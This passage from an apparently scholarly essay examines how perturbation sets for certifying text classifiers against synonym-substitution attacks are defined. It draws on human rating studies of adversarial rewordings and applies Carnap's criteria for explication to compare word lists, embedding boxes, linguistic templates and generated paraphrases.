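SAFER's training greatly reduced fickle errors in every row but increased obstinate ones. Chen and colleagues' own method trains the model to treat a text and its synonym version as similar, and a text and its antonym version as different. With this method, 34.3% of antonym attacks and 25.7% of synonym attacks succeeded against BERT on the inference task. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, but the synonym rate is higher than SAFER's.

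Unlike the errors about digits, these obstinate errors are not certified. SAFER's word vectors separate antonyms, so antonyms should normally fall outside its perturbation set, and no certificate required the model to keep its label when a word was replaced by its antonym. The training probably made the models less sensitive to changes it was not designed to cover.

The antonym figures also depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that an antonym changes the correct label, though they admit that it sometimes doesn't. In their example, the premise is that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun". They say that changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether it follows that "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its verdict there is right, but the attack counts as a success. The effect also varied with the kind of change. When they added or removed "not"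 instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off for duplicate questions but no significant one for inference.

Models can be obstinate even without robustness training. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave 50 published programming problems to six leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They reversed a key word in each problem, such as "max" to "min", and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem. The programs still passed 46% of the time, presumably because the models had solved the original problem. Hiding the function's descriptive name reduced this to 34%, which suggests that the models partly relied on the name to recognise a familiar problem.

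The other 54% did not necessarily solve the new problem. Ismailov and Asanova counted a model as having adapted whenever its program failed the old tests, and a broken program would fail them too.

### Testing the set with pairs of texts

A contrast set tests directly for obstinate errors by using nearly identical texts with different correct labels. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents a 416-item contrast set for detecting misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Some items use a misogynistic expression, while others only mention or condemn it. The paper scores models by pair consistency, which credits a model only when it labels both texts in a pair correctly. A classifier that called every item misogynistic would label one text in each pair correctly, but its pair consistency would be zero.

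A certificate that covered both texts in such a pair would require the same verdict for both, which is inconsistent with their different labels. A builder could therefore use contrast sets to check a perturbation rule before training a model. If the rule generates one text in a pair from the other, it allows too many perturbations. This check needs correct labels for the pairs but no criterion of synonymy. A rule that passes could still be unsafe, because it might fail on a pair that nobody has written.

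Researchers often make such pairs by asking people to edit a text just enough to change its label, and they call the result counterfactually edited data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined 529 restaurant reviews that people had edited in this way to change the opinion of the food or the service. According to the majority of five other readers, 89 of the edits failed to change the intended label. The paper deliberately included many failures, so this is not a typical failure rate. Two automated judges together rejected 84% of the failed edits, but they also rejected half of the successful ones, partly because of awkward phrasing or other changes in meaning.

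Checking whether altered inputs keep their original labels can greatly change how robust a model appears. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked six models that choose between given options, in tasks such as detecting spam. They counted every case in which an altered input turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. They then gave the altered inputs to two other language models and kept a case only if both gave the original correct answer. The attacks' success rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6% on the model used to design them, and from 38.9–51.9% to 12.5–22.5% on the other five.

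In many of the apparent failures, therefore, the edit may have changed the correct answer or removed the information needed to find it. But an edit that misleads a classifier can also mislead the checking models, so some real failures were probably left out of the count. The two checking models were also producing the labels that the classifier was meant to produce, so if they were reliable on altered texts and cheap enough to run, a builder could use them instead.

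### Whether people agree more about labels

Labels might still be a better basis for a guarantee than meanings if people agreed about labels more often, and in many cases they probably do. "The acting is superb, the script is clever and the tickets were cheap" is positive, and it stays positive if "inexpensive" replaces "cheap", whether or not the two words are synonyms. A task with only two labels ignores most differences in meaning, including most of the doubtful ones.

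But a text can have a clear meaning and a doubtful label. Readers all understand "The first half is superb and the second half is dreadful", but they could easily disagree about whether it is positive or negative. The builder could find a perfect paraphrase of this review and still not know which label to preserve.

Altered inputs can also be harder to label than the originals, so clear labels on a test set don't guarantee clear labels on the perturbation sets around it. All the people in Tramèr and colleagues' study agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. After the program changed a few pixels, a majority of at least 70% gave 55 images a new label and 34 their old one, leaving 11 with no such majority. (The paper gives 18, but its three figures then add up to 107.)

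Readers may disagree about whether a post is abusive. If someone quotes an insult to condemn it, one reader may see a useful warning and another may object to seeing the insult repeated. When a language model was given the 416 Hinglish items without their labels, its answers matched every label. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* treats this match as evidence that the labels are sound, but calls the score an optimistic ceiling. The result doesn't show that a particular website's users would agree with the labels.

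The website could settle the matter by publishing a rule that allows or forbids quoted insults. The rule would explicate "abusive", and the stipulation would concern the labels instead of the permitted swaps. The website is in a better position to stipulate than the builder of a synonym list, because it has authority over its own rules, while the builder has no authority over what English words mean.

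For inference tasks, preserving the label instead of the meaning does very little to avoid the problem of indeterminate synonymy. The correct label depends on whether one sentence entails another, and some researchers count two expressions as equivalent when each entails the other. On that criterion, a complete set of correct inference labels would settle every question of synonymy between sentences, so anyone who doubts that synonymy is determinate has equal reason to doubt that the labels are. Even the example about the weather is less clear than Chen and colleagues suggest, because people can "go out and have fun" at a cinema, in which case nothing follows about outdoor activities.

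### Answers that someone can check

Disagreement between readers matters less when an answer can be checked against something other than their opinion. In mathematics, for example, a builder can check whether an edit has changed the final answer. *EST-PRM* (2026) asked three researchers to examine a sample of 500 altered chains of mathematical reasoning. Edits that added steps preserved the final answer in 99.2% of cases and the validity of the reasoning in 96.4%. The researchers agreed well overall, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper doesn't give separate agreement scores for the two questions, so we can't tell which was easier to agree on.

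Labels are also easier to get for such tasks, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A computer may need only a second to test a program that took a long time to write. The builder can then check many variants without already having a perfect model.

But even if a program passes its tests, people can disagree about whether the model should have written it or asked for details missing from the question. Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more words from each programming problem. As long as the function's name remained, about 85% of the programs still passed. The paper's abstract treats this as a fault, because the models should have noticed that information was missing. Elsewhere the paper describes the same deletions as harmless noise and the models as "correctly tolerant" of them.

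An outside fact can even make label preservation useless as a requirement. Suppose a classifier reads company news and predicts whether the share price will rise the next day, and the correct label is what the price did. No edit to the news can change that label, so replacing "profit" with "loss" preserves it, and so does replacing the whole report with an unrelated text. *B*(*x*) could then contain every possible text, and only a classifier that ignored the news could have a certificate. The builder here needs to preserve the evidence that the report gives, which is much closer to its meaning.

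One of Lan and colleagues' tasks is predicting prices. The success rate on this task fell from 85.9% to 19.7% after the label check for the model they used to design the attacks. If the correct answer was the actual price movement, the edits can't have changed it, so the check must have shown only that the other two models couldn't predict it from the altered data.

Lan and colleagues require that edits to ordinary text preserve both the label and the meaning that matters to the task. They reject changes of fact, quantity or intent even when the labels agree. Tran (2026) also aims to preserve meaning in *perturber*, a tool that makes 68 kinds of edit, and measures how well each kind does so.

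## Whether readers judge the stipulated variants equivalent

A builder who calls a perturbation set meaning-preserving predicts that readers will judge its members equivalent, and Tran and many other researchers have tried to test such predictions. Their results are relevant to Carnap's requirement that a new concept be similar to the one it replaces. But the results are evidence only if claims about what words mean can be right or wrong, which Carnap defended and Quine doubted.

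### Asking speakers about cases that do not exist

Quine had written that until somebody defines synonymy, a lexicographer has nothing to be right or wrong about. Carnap answered in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (*Philosophical Studies*, April 1955). He imagined a linguist who knows no German and studies how one speaker, Karl, uses it. By asking about particular animals, the linguist can find out which ones Karl calls "Hund" (dog), which he refuses to call that, and which leave him undecided. Carnap's opponents accepted this but denied that the linguist could go on to discover what "Hund" means.

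Suppose two linguists agree on which animals Karl would call "Pferd". One writes in his dictionary that "Pferd" means "horse", and the other that it means "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both entries fit every animal in the world. Carnap took Quine to think that the linguists could then choose whichever entry they found simpler. Carnap proposed asking Karl about imaginary cases instead. A linguist can describe an animal like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". If he says no, that supports "horse", and if he says yes, that supports "horse or unicorn". Carnap thought ordinary people could answer such questions because they already talk about plans, dreams and fairy tales.

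On this account, the meaning of a word for a speaker is roughly the condition a thing must satisfy before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same meaning for that speaker then. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" could therefore be synonyms for one reader and not for another. We could test this by asking readers about a film whose special effects cost a fortune but look crude. A reader who would say that the effects look "cheap" but not "inexpensive" doesn't use the words as synonyms.

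Karl can say of almost any living animal whether it is a "Mensch" (human being). But if the linguist describes a creature halfway between a man and a dog, or a man and a hawk, Karl may not know what to say, because he has never needed to decide. Carnap concluded that the meaning of "Mensch" is not quite clear even to Karl. He represented this with two conditions. Karl applies the word to anything that meets the first and denies that it applies to anything that meets the second. Anything that meets neither falls in what Carnap called the zone of vagueness.

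Carnap limited his account to the part of meaning that affects whether a sentence is true, and set aside emotional associations. If Karl would call exactly the same people "skinny" and "slim", the words are synonyms by his test. Someone building a sentiment classifier would therefore also have to ask readers what attitude each word conveys.

Carnap then imagined a robot that uses language. When shown an object or given a description of one, it can answer yes or no to whether a word applies, or abstain. An investigator could question the robot as the linguist questions Karl. But with a detailed enough blueprint, the investigator could calculate its answers for whole classes of cases, including descriptions of unicorns or of iron that is liquid at 60 °F. Carnap considered this method more powerful than questioning because it can give general results rather than only individual answers.

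A verifier can use a classifier's weights to prove a claim about its output on every stipulated variant in *B*(*x*). No comparable description of readers exists, so whoever builds *B*(*x*) has to question them about a few texts at a time. The evidence that readers judge these variants equivalent to *x* therefore comes from a small sample.

After writing the paper, Carnap came across a 1953 book by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, *Interpretation and Preciseness*, and described it in a note. Næss had used questionnaires about pairs of sentences in specified contexts. One question was whether the two sentences expressed the same assertion to the reader. Another was whether the reader could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject the other. The second question resembles the "Pferd" test. The first relies on sameness of assertion, which Quine could have questioned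 just as he questioned synonymy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers proposed a refinement of Carnap's method in 2012. But a builder only needs readers' answers to be stable and similar enough to predict, which is less than Carnap was trying to establish.

### How people rated reworded texts

Most of the human studies date from 2018 to 2023 and concern attacks on BERT or smaller networks. They remain relevant to certification because the lists of substitutes in certified sets have hardly changed since 2018. Researchers asked questions closer to Næss's first question than to his second.

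Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 reviews, each paired with a version that had misled the classifier, and asked how similar they were. The average rating was 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). They concluded that the perceived difference was small, although 2.23 is close to the middle of the scale. Jia and colleagues cited this study when they based their certified sets on the same substitutions.

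Morris and colleagues thought raters shouldn't be asked whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when the texts differ by only a few words, even if those words matter. They instead highlighted the changes and asked whether these preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 (agree) as the pass mark. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and collected ten answers on each. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, and TextFooler averaged 3.28.

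In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers to judge substitutions one at a time, each in a short fragment of text. Five workers rated each of 100 substitutions per attack, using a scale from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved. Of the four attacks, TextFooler had the highest average, 3.47, and 24% of its substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to suggest words that would fit in the gap. Only 3% of BAE's substitutions scored above 5. Many words fit a sentence without preserving its meaning, as "good" and "bad" both fit "Today was a ... day".

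Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many whole attacks preserve the meaning. If 24% of single substitutions are acceptable, and each is independent of the others, then every substitution is acceptable in about 6% of attacks with two substitutions and about 1.4% of those with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they calculated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

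Hauser and colleagues extrapolated this figure, because their raters did not judge whole attacks. They accept that substitutions are not independent, but argue that the estimate, if anything, overstates how many attacks would pass. It could also be too low. If every substitution were acceptable in 24% of texts and none were acceptable in the rest, 24% of attacks would pass however many words they changed.

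The largest of these studies avoids this problem by showing people complete texts. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 adults and used texts of up to 50 words from nine attacks. Each participant compared four altered texts with the originals and said whether the meaning was the same, choosing from "no", "somehow", "almost" and "yes". Scored from 1 to 4, these answers averaged 2.11, just above "somehow". Scores tended to fall as more words were altered. Participants also labelled altered texts correctly less often than originals.

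The table shows the averages from all four studies on a common scale, from 0 for the answer least favourable to the altered texts to 100 for the most favourable. The first row combines the attack by Alzantot and colleagues with a faster version by Jia and colleagues, which Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

| Attack | Alzantot and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Hauser and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
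|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot's attack or the faster version | 59 | 43 | – | 56 |
| TextFooler | – | 57 | 41 | 49 |
| PWWS | – | – | 28 | 36 |
| BERT-Attack | – | – | 26 | 36 |
| BAE | – | – | 14 | 23 |

No score reaches 60. The questions, texts and raters differed between studies, so small gaps between columns mean little. But both Hauser et al. and Dyrmishi et al. rank the four attacks they have in common in the same order, though PWWS and BERT-Attack are almost level in the later study. The first two rows are less consistent. TextFooler did better than Alzantot's attack in one study and worse than a faster version of that attack in another, perhaps because the two versions follow different restrictions.

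### Successful attacks and the whole set

These ratings concern the attack share, which is the share of successful attacks that change the meaning. They don't measure the set share, which is the share of all members of the perturbation set *B*(*x*) that change the meaning. The set share is the relevant figure for a certificate, because a certificate covers every member of *B*(*x*). A review with a certificate has no attack share, since no attack within *B*(*x*) can succeed.

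Attack programs tend to choose unusual substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed from news articles occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. All four attacks they studied tended to choose words relatively distant from the originals. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compared such programs with people who tried to mislead a classifier by hand. The people's replacements were significantly closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except a genetic algorithm, the kind of search Alzantot and colleagues use. A typical entry on a substitution list therefore probably changes meaning less than the ratings of attacks suggest.

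But a typical member of *B*(*x*) contains far more substitutions than an attack needs. Alzantot's program can stop as soon as the verdict changes, and it may alter at most 20% of a review's words. A random member of *B*(*x*) changes nearly every word that can change, which is 29 words on average in the earlier example of a review with 33 open positions and nine allowed words at each. Suppose that only one of the eight substitutes at each position alters the meaning. The chance that a random member contains none of these is (8/9)^33, or about 2%. The set share would then be about 98%, even though seven-eighths of the substitutes preserve the meaning.

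The set share could thus be higher or lower than the attack share. A certificate can still be true when the set share is high, but the classifier then has to ignore many differences that readers notice. The set share also counts all 10^31 versions of a review equally. Nobody will ever write most of them, so a builder may care more about the versions people are likely to write.

The closest evidence about whole lists comes from *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), which sorted all the candidate words that several attacks considered. Most of the synonyms belonged to the wrong sense of the original word, like "inexpensive" in a sentence about how special effects look. Candidates that were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word were mostly unrelated to it. However, the paper sorted the words using WordNet instead of readers, and it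 used the lists from before the attacks filtered them. A language-model filter like the one Jia and colleagues use would remove some of these words.

A builder could estimate the set share directly by drawing members of *B*(*x*) at random and showing them to readers. With 300 texts, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. This would test only one side of Carnap's similarity criterion, because it would not show which harmless rewordings the set leaves out. To test the other side, the builder could ask people to reword reviews freely and count how many of their versions belong to the set.

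### Programs that judge equivalence

People can rate a few hundred texts, but the lists of Jia and colleagues have up to 205,000 entries. Builders therefore want a program that matches readers' judgments of equivalence.

Many attacks use a sentence encoder to turn each text into a vector, and accept a variant if its vector is close enough to the original's. According to Morris and colleagues, similarity scores from TextFooler's encoder had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of ordinary sentence pairs. Such scores are less reliable for attacks. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept substitutions with higher similarity scores, but BAE, which required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 compared with BERT-Attack's 0.2, still had the worst ratings. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) found no strong correlation between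 human ratings and two automatic measures of similarity. This may be partly because an attack program searches for texts that pass the similarity check and mislead the classifier, so it tends to find texts that the check wrongly accepts.

TextFooler's filter also let the meaning drift, because after each substitution it compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues made the filter compare every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

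Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter similarity limits. Raters agreed on average that one word could replace another when the cosine similarity of their vectors was about 0.9, and that a whole passage kept its meaning when the sentence similarity was at least 0.98. With both limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 out of 5 on three sets of reviews, but its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

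Certified sets use looser limits for words. SAFER accepts a similarity of 0.8. If all vectors have length 1, the distance limit of 0.5 in the two growth-bound papers corresponds to a similarity of 0.875, or 0.75 if 0.5 is the squared distance. A limit of 0.9 would agree better with the average reader, but Hauser and colleagues object that it would also exclude many substitutions that people accept.

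An entailment model could instead check whether each text follows from the other. But the models that Chen, Ji and Evans tested often gave the same result after a word was replaced with its opposite. A model with this weakness could classify two variants as equivalent even when one reverses the other's meaning.

Recent work often uses a large language model as the judge. In *The Power of Order* (2026), the model ranked answers to questions about tables much as people did, and matched their rankings more closely than a score based on shared words. However, comparing an answer with a correct one may be easier than deciding whether a reworded review has kept its meaning.

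*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides a more direct test. Two people and the model judged 150 examples for equivalence using the same instructions. The model's agreement with the two people was 0.68 and 0.64, and their agreement with each other was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These scores are close enough that the model could reasonably stand in for another reader. But where the two people disagreed, we can't use their judgements to decide whether the model was right.

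Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs of texts, three times each. The model was set to choose its most probable answer every time, so the repetitions could reveal little about its uncertainty. Tran also worried that a judge might approve texts because they were almost identical, so Tran measured how many characters had changed. This makes it harder to get a high score from trivial edits, but doesn't show that the judge noticed the important ones. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes only a few characters, and a judge can also be wrong about a heavily altered text.

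Some of Tran's low scores result more from an ambiguity in the question than from the edits. The judge often treated a text as changed when an edit added a framing passage before it, even though all the original words remained. Whether such an edit preserves the meaning depends on whether the question is about the original passage or the whole message. A builder has to decide which of these to ask about before putting the question to a person or a program.

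### Mistakes, differences and undecided cases

Some disagreement between readers is plainly noise. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They had apparently thought the question was whether both words fit, so Hauser and colleagues added a note to clarify it. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers also rated how similar pairs of identical texts were. The paper suggests that the length of film reviews made it harder to tell whether two were identical.

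But not all of the disagreement looks like carelessness. In the study by Morris and colleagues, an average of 5.09 of the ten judges chose the most common answer, compared with about 3.8 if they had picked at random from the five answers. The average was still only 5.6 for variants that met the stricter sentence limit, although both averages count "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. And the two people whose agreement about equivalence was 0.63 reached 0.79 on the same examples when they judged whether a model's output contained a hallucination.

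Average ratings hide the reasons for this. If ten readers give a text an average of 3 out of 5, all of them may be unsure, or half may be certain that the meaning has changed and half certain that it hasn't. Asking the same readers again a week later, with "I can't say" as a possible answer, would help to separate three cases:

- A reader who changes her answer for no apparent reason has probably made a mistake at least once.
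- Two readers who each repeat a different answer may use the words differently. Carnap's definition of synonymy is relative to a speaker, so both can be right.
- A reader who repeatedly says she can't decide is in Carnap's zone of vagueness.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that native speakers rated meaning as less well preserved than people with a limited working knowledge of English did. This is a difference of the second kind, or perhaps a mixture of the first two. The less proficient readers may have missed some changes, but if they are among the classifier's users, the builder still has reason to care how they interpret the text.

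These results would probably not have surprised Quine. Carnap reports that Quine and Morton White expected any successful explication of a concept like synonymy to make it a matter of degree. In 1974 Quine accepted a form of analyticity that depends on "social uniformity", in which a sentence is analytic if everybody learns that it is true by learning its words. A builder can use a concept that comes in degrees or depends on shared habits, because a published rule can set a cut-off.

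### Accepted, rejected and undecided variants

Carnap's two conditions suggest sorting the members of *B*(*x*) into three classes. A builder might call a variant accepted if at least eight out of ten readers consider it harmless, rejected if at most two do, and undecided otherwise. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, already let judges answer "similar", "ambiguous" or "dissimilar". The limits of eight and two are also stipulations, so the builder should publish them with the list.

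The builder has good reason to keep the variants readers accept and remove the ones they reject, because otherwise the list would contradict their judgments. But if readers can't say whether replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" changes the meaning of a hotel review, the builder can include the substitution without contradicting them, much as Carnap's builder could decide whether a raven must be black. The relocation objection is weakest for undecided variants like this one, because no fact about how these readers use the words could show that the choice was wrong.

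This holds only if individual readers are undecided. If five readers firmly accept a variant and five firmly reject it, including it contradicts half of them, and the builder has to decide whose reading matters. Carnap was describing a single speaker, so he didn't face this problem.

Readers also can't sort 10^31 texts. They can sort the entries on the lists, each in its context, but this doesn't show whether they would accept the entries in combination. Suppose that each of the 33 positions has eight substitutes, of which readers accept six, reject one and are undecided about one. If the builder removes the rejected substitutes, about 99% of the remaining texts still contain at least one undecided substitute. If the builder removes the undecided ones as well, each position has seven words left, counting the original, which gives about 8 × 10^27 texts. Readers have accepted every substitution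 in these texts separately, but the builder would still need to show them a random sample to find out whether they accept about 28 substitutions in the same text.

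## Choosing among perturbation sets by Carnap's criteria

Readers' judgements mainly help assess similarity, which is only one of Carnap's four criteria. If a perturbation set contained only the original review, no reader could object to its members, but a certificate over it would guarantee almost nothing. Someone building a perturbation set also has to consider exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, especially when comparing a word-neighbour list with alternatives as different as a region of vectors, a linguistic rule or a program that writes paraphrases.

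Carnap's criteria have already been used in machine learning. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) used them to measure how well a text explains an AI system. Their program estimates how well the text answers basic questions, such as why, how and what for, about each aspect of its subject, and averages the results. They interpreted similarity as detail, exactness as clarity, and fruitfulness as usefulness in other explanations, and treated simplicity as subordinate. In experiments with more than 190 participants, explainability rose and fell with the scores.

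Carnap's criteria are about replacing one concept with another, so Sovrano and Vitali apply them rather loosely when they use them for explaining a system to its users. The criteria fit a perturbation set better, because it replaces a concept. A single score would hide conflicts between the criteria, and Carnap gave no weights for combining them, so it is better to judge a set on each criterion separately.

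### Regions in a sentence-embedding space

*NLP Verification* uses the sentence encoder Sentence-BERT to compare whole sentences, instead of comparing words one at a time as a neighbour list does. A small network then classifies the vector the encoder produces. One of the paper's tasks is to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, because new laws forbid chatbots from misleading people about this.

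The builder starts with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and makes six altered versions, for instance by repeating a word or changing the word order. Sentence-BERT turns the seven sentences into seven vectors. As in interval bound propagation, the lowest and highest values at each position in the vectors form a box. *B*(*x*) is the set of all sentences whose vectors lie inside the box, including ones nobody has thought of. If a verifier proves that the network gives the same verdict at every point in the box, the whole system gives that verdict on every sentence in *B*(*x*).

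Almost none of the points in the box correspond to a sentence. The box has 100 dimensions and about 10^30 corners, but it was built from only seven sentences. *NLP Verification* calls this mismatch the embedding gap and measures its effects by verifiability and generalisability. Verifiability is the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is the share of reworded sentences, drawn from a separate collection, whose vectors fall inside the boxes. Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences, and in the extreme case a builder could verify every box without covering any new sentence. Boxes built around altered sentences did better on both measures than fixed-size cubes around single sentences.

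A box can also contain the wrong sentences. In the paper's example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the vector of the second sentence falls in the box, the proof guarantees that the system will misclassify it. The builder can move a side of the box inwards to exclude such a sentence, but only after finding it.

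### Families defined by a linguistic rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that word swaps cover too little of what people do with language. A proof that a classifier handles every listed swap in "the movie was good" doesn't show whether it handles "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing linguistic rules instead, where a rule takes a text and a task and produces new texts that show some feature of language, such as negation or sarcasm. They count a rule as acceptable only if an imagined oracle accepts every text it produces. The oracle always solves the task correctly and rejects texts that don't belong to it, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews.

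In practice they used templates, such as "This [genre] movie is not [intensifier] [negative word]", which they labelled positive. Ten words for each gap would give 1,000 sentences.

Unlike other perturbation sets, their rules may reverse the correct label. The negation rule, for example, turns "the movie was good" into "a bad film", so the classifier's output has to change. They also define robustness by average accuracy. A classifier with accuracy *p* on the task is robust to a rule if its average accuracy on the rule's texts is at least *p* − *τ*, where *τ* is a small allowance. If *p* is 90% and *τ* is 5 percentage points, the classifier could get 150 of the 1,000 sentences wrong and still count as robust.

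A builder can get a certificate for a template by running the classifier on every sentence the template produces and checking that the verdict never changes, since all those sentences have the same label. Larger families of sentences need a proof. A 2021 method called ARC analyses whole families of programmed text changes at once, though according to Bouri and Saoud its performance drops sharply beyond two substitutions.

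### Paraphrases from a generator

A builder can also ask a language model for paraphrases. *NLP Verification* prompted Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, to rephrase each sentence five times. A language model can change a sentence's word order and length, which a neighbour list can't, but it also makes mistakes. Vicuna's versions of "How long will I be contagious?" included "How many years will I be contagious?", which a doctor might answer differently.

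The paper uses these paraphrases to build and test boxes. A builder could instead give a statistical guarantee about the generator. If the verdict is the same on 3,000 independently drawn paraphrases of a review, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the generator's paraphrases of that review would change the verdict. As with any random test, a hostile writer can still search for a paraphrase that does.

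Randomized smoothing gets more out of a sample, because a theorem extends the result to every input within some distance. Zhang and colleagues quote the formula for a program that adds normally distributed noise to its input. If the leading verdict gets a share *p*₁ of the vote and the runner-up *p*₂, the result can't change as long as the input moves by less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

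where *σ* is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 90% and 10%, *R* is about 1.28*σ*.

The formula requires a distance between the two inputs, and it isn't clear what distance would suit a free paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues certify changes to words but not rephrasings of whole sentences, partly because they think such rephrasings seldom preserve the meaning. To extend smoothing to a generator, the builder would need an overlap like the one in SAFER's proof, between the paraphrases drawn from a review and those drawn from each of its variants. The builder would have to show that this overlap exists for every variant, without having a list of them.

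### The four kinds of set compared

| Kind of set | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-neighbour lists | Weak: readers reject many swaps, and most paraphrases are missing | High: anyone can read the lists | Many proofs, but mixed evidence of protection beyond the lists | Short rule, large table of vectors |
| Boxes in embedding space | Uncertain: a box may hold few sentences, or wrong ones | High for testing a sentence, low for seeing what is inside | Proofs can reach unforeseen sentences | Depends on a whole encoder |
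| Linguistic rules | Good within a narrow range, if the labels are right | High for templates, low if only an oracle could apply the rule | Shows which constructions a model misreads | Best of the four |
| Generated paraphrases | Widest range, with some errors | Low: probabilities instead of a boundary | Limits the average failure rate, not the worst case | Short instruction, very large model |

The verdicts on similarity rest on uneven evidence. In the human studies, people rated word substitutions on a scale from 0 to 100, and no attack reached 60. The evidence for boxes is indirect. Raters in the study by Morris and colleagues, which used a different encoder, accepted a changed passage on average only when its similarity to the original was at least 0.98. A box that matched readers' judgements might therefore be too small to hold more than a few sentences. Templates look safer, but they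 can produce "This horror movie is not extremely boring" with the label "positive", which many readers would call faint praise at best.

A box is exact in the sense that anyone with the encoder can test whether a given sentence belongs to it, but a person looking at it sees only pairs of numbers. The encoder is also part of the system under test, so a fault in it can make the results look better. If it gave nearly the same vector to every question about chatbots, a small box would contain them all and the proof would be easy, even though some of the questions needed a different answer. *NLP Verification* therefore proposes reporting embedding errors alongside the other two measures.

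A perturbation set defined by a generator may have no boundary. A language model that samples freely gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the set of everything it might write is close to the set of all texts. The builder could instead define the set as the 3,000 paraphrases already drawn. That set is exact, and running the classifier on each text in it gives a certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover other texts an attacker could write.

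Carnap used simplicity only to choose between candidates that do about equally well on his other criteria. These four do not, so simplicity does not decide between them, even though they differ greatly in size. A template and its word lists fit on a page. A neighbour list for 50,000 words, with 300 numbers per word, depends on 15 million numbers, and the version of Vicuna in *NLP Verification* has 13 billion parameters.

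### How one word decides the result

Whether a certificate exists can depend on the choice of set. Suppose the three-word review from the earlier example is "great cheap fun". With nine allowed words at each position, the lowest possible total was 0.5, so all 729 versions received a positive verdict. If the builder allows one more substitute for "cheap", the word "shoddy", with a score of −0.9, the lowest total becomes 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the certificate no longer holds. The set now contains 9 × 10 × 9 = 810 texts. The classifier still gives a positive verdict on the original 729, and perhaps on 80 of the 81 new ones.

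If "shoddy" is the ninth-nearest neighbour of "cheap", a rule that takes eight neighbours gives a certificate and a rule that takes nine does not. The builder has a good reason to leave "shoddy" out, because "great shoddy fun" doesn't mean the same as "great cheap fun". But the builder might instead remove it because the proof failed, which is a bad reason, and readers can't tell from the final list which reason it was.

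Across a whole test set, too, if one rule's perturbation sets always contain another's, a fixed classifier can't have more certificates on the larger sets than on the smaller ones. If each perturbation set contains only the original text, certified accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The best CNN of Jia and colleagues therefore scores 81% on these smallest possible sets, compared with 74.2% on their neighbour lists.

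Published results for BERT defended with SAFER show a much larger difference:

| Texts on which the verdict must stay the same | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| The original review only | 93.5% |
| SAFER's synonym lists | 87.35%, certified |
| Everything TextFooler can produce | 9.5% at most |

The middle figure comes from Ye and colleagues and the other two from Bouri and Saoud, who tested the attack on 500 reviews, so the models and samples differed. The last figure is an upper limit because a review can't be certified if an attack within the set succeeds. Even so, "certified robust" could mean that this defence is excellent or nearly worthless, depending on the set.

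Smaller sets therefore give better figures, so builders who want to lead a comparison are tempted to use them. Choosing which result to quote has a similar effect. Bouri and Saoud's introduction quotes only the 84.3% accuracy that their two-way LSTM kept on film reviews against an attack using HowNet, a dictionary database. The model kept 76.8% against an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet and 77.8% against the attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

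### Four remedies

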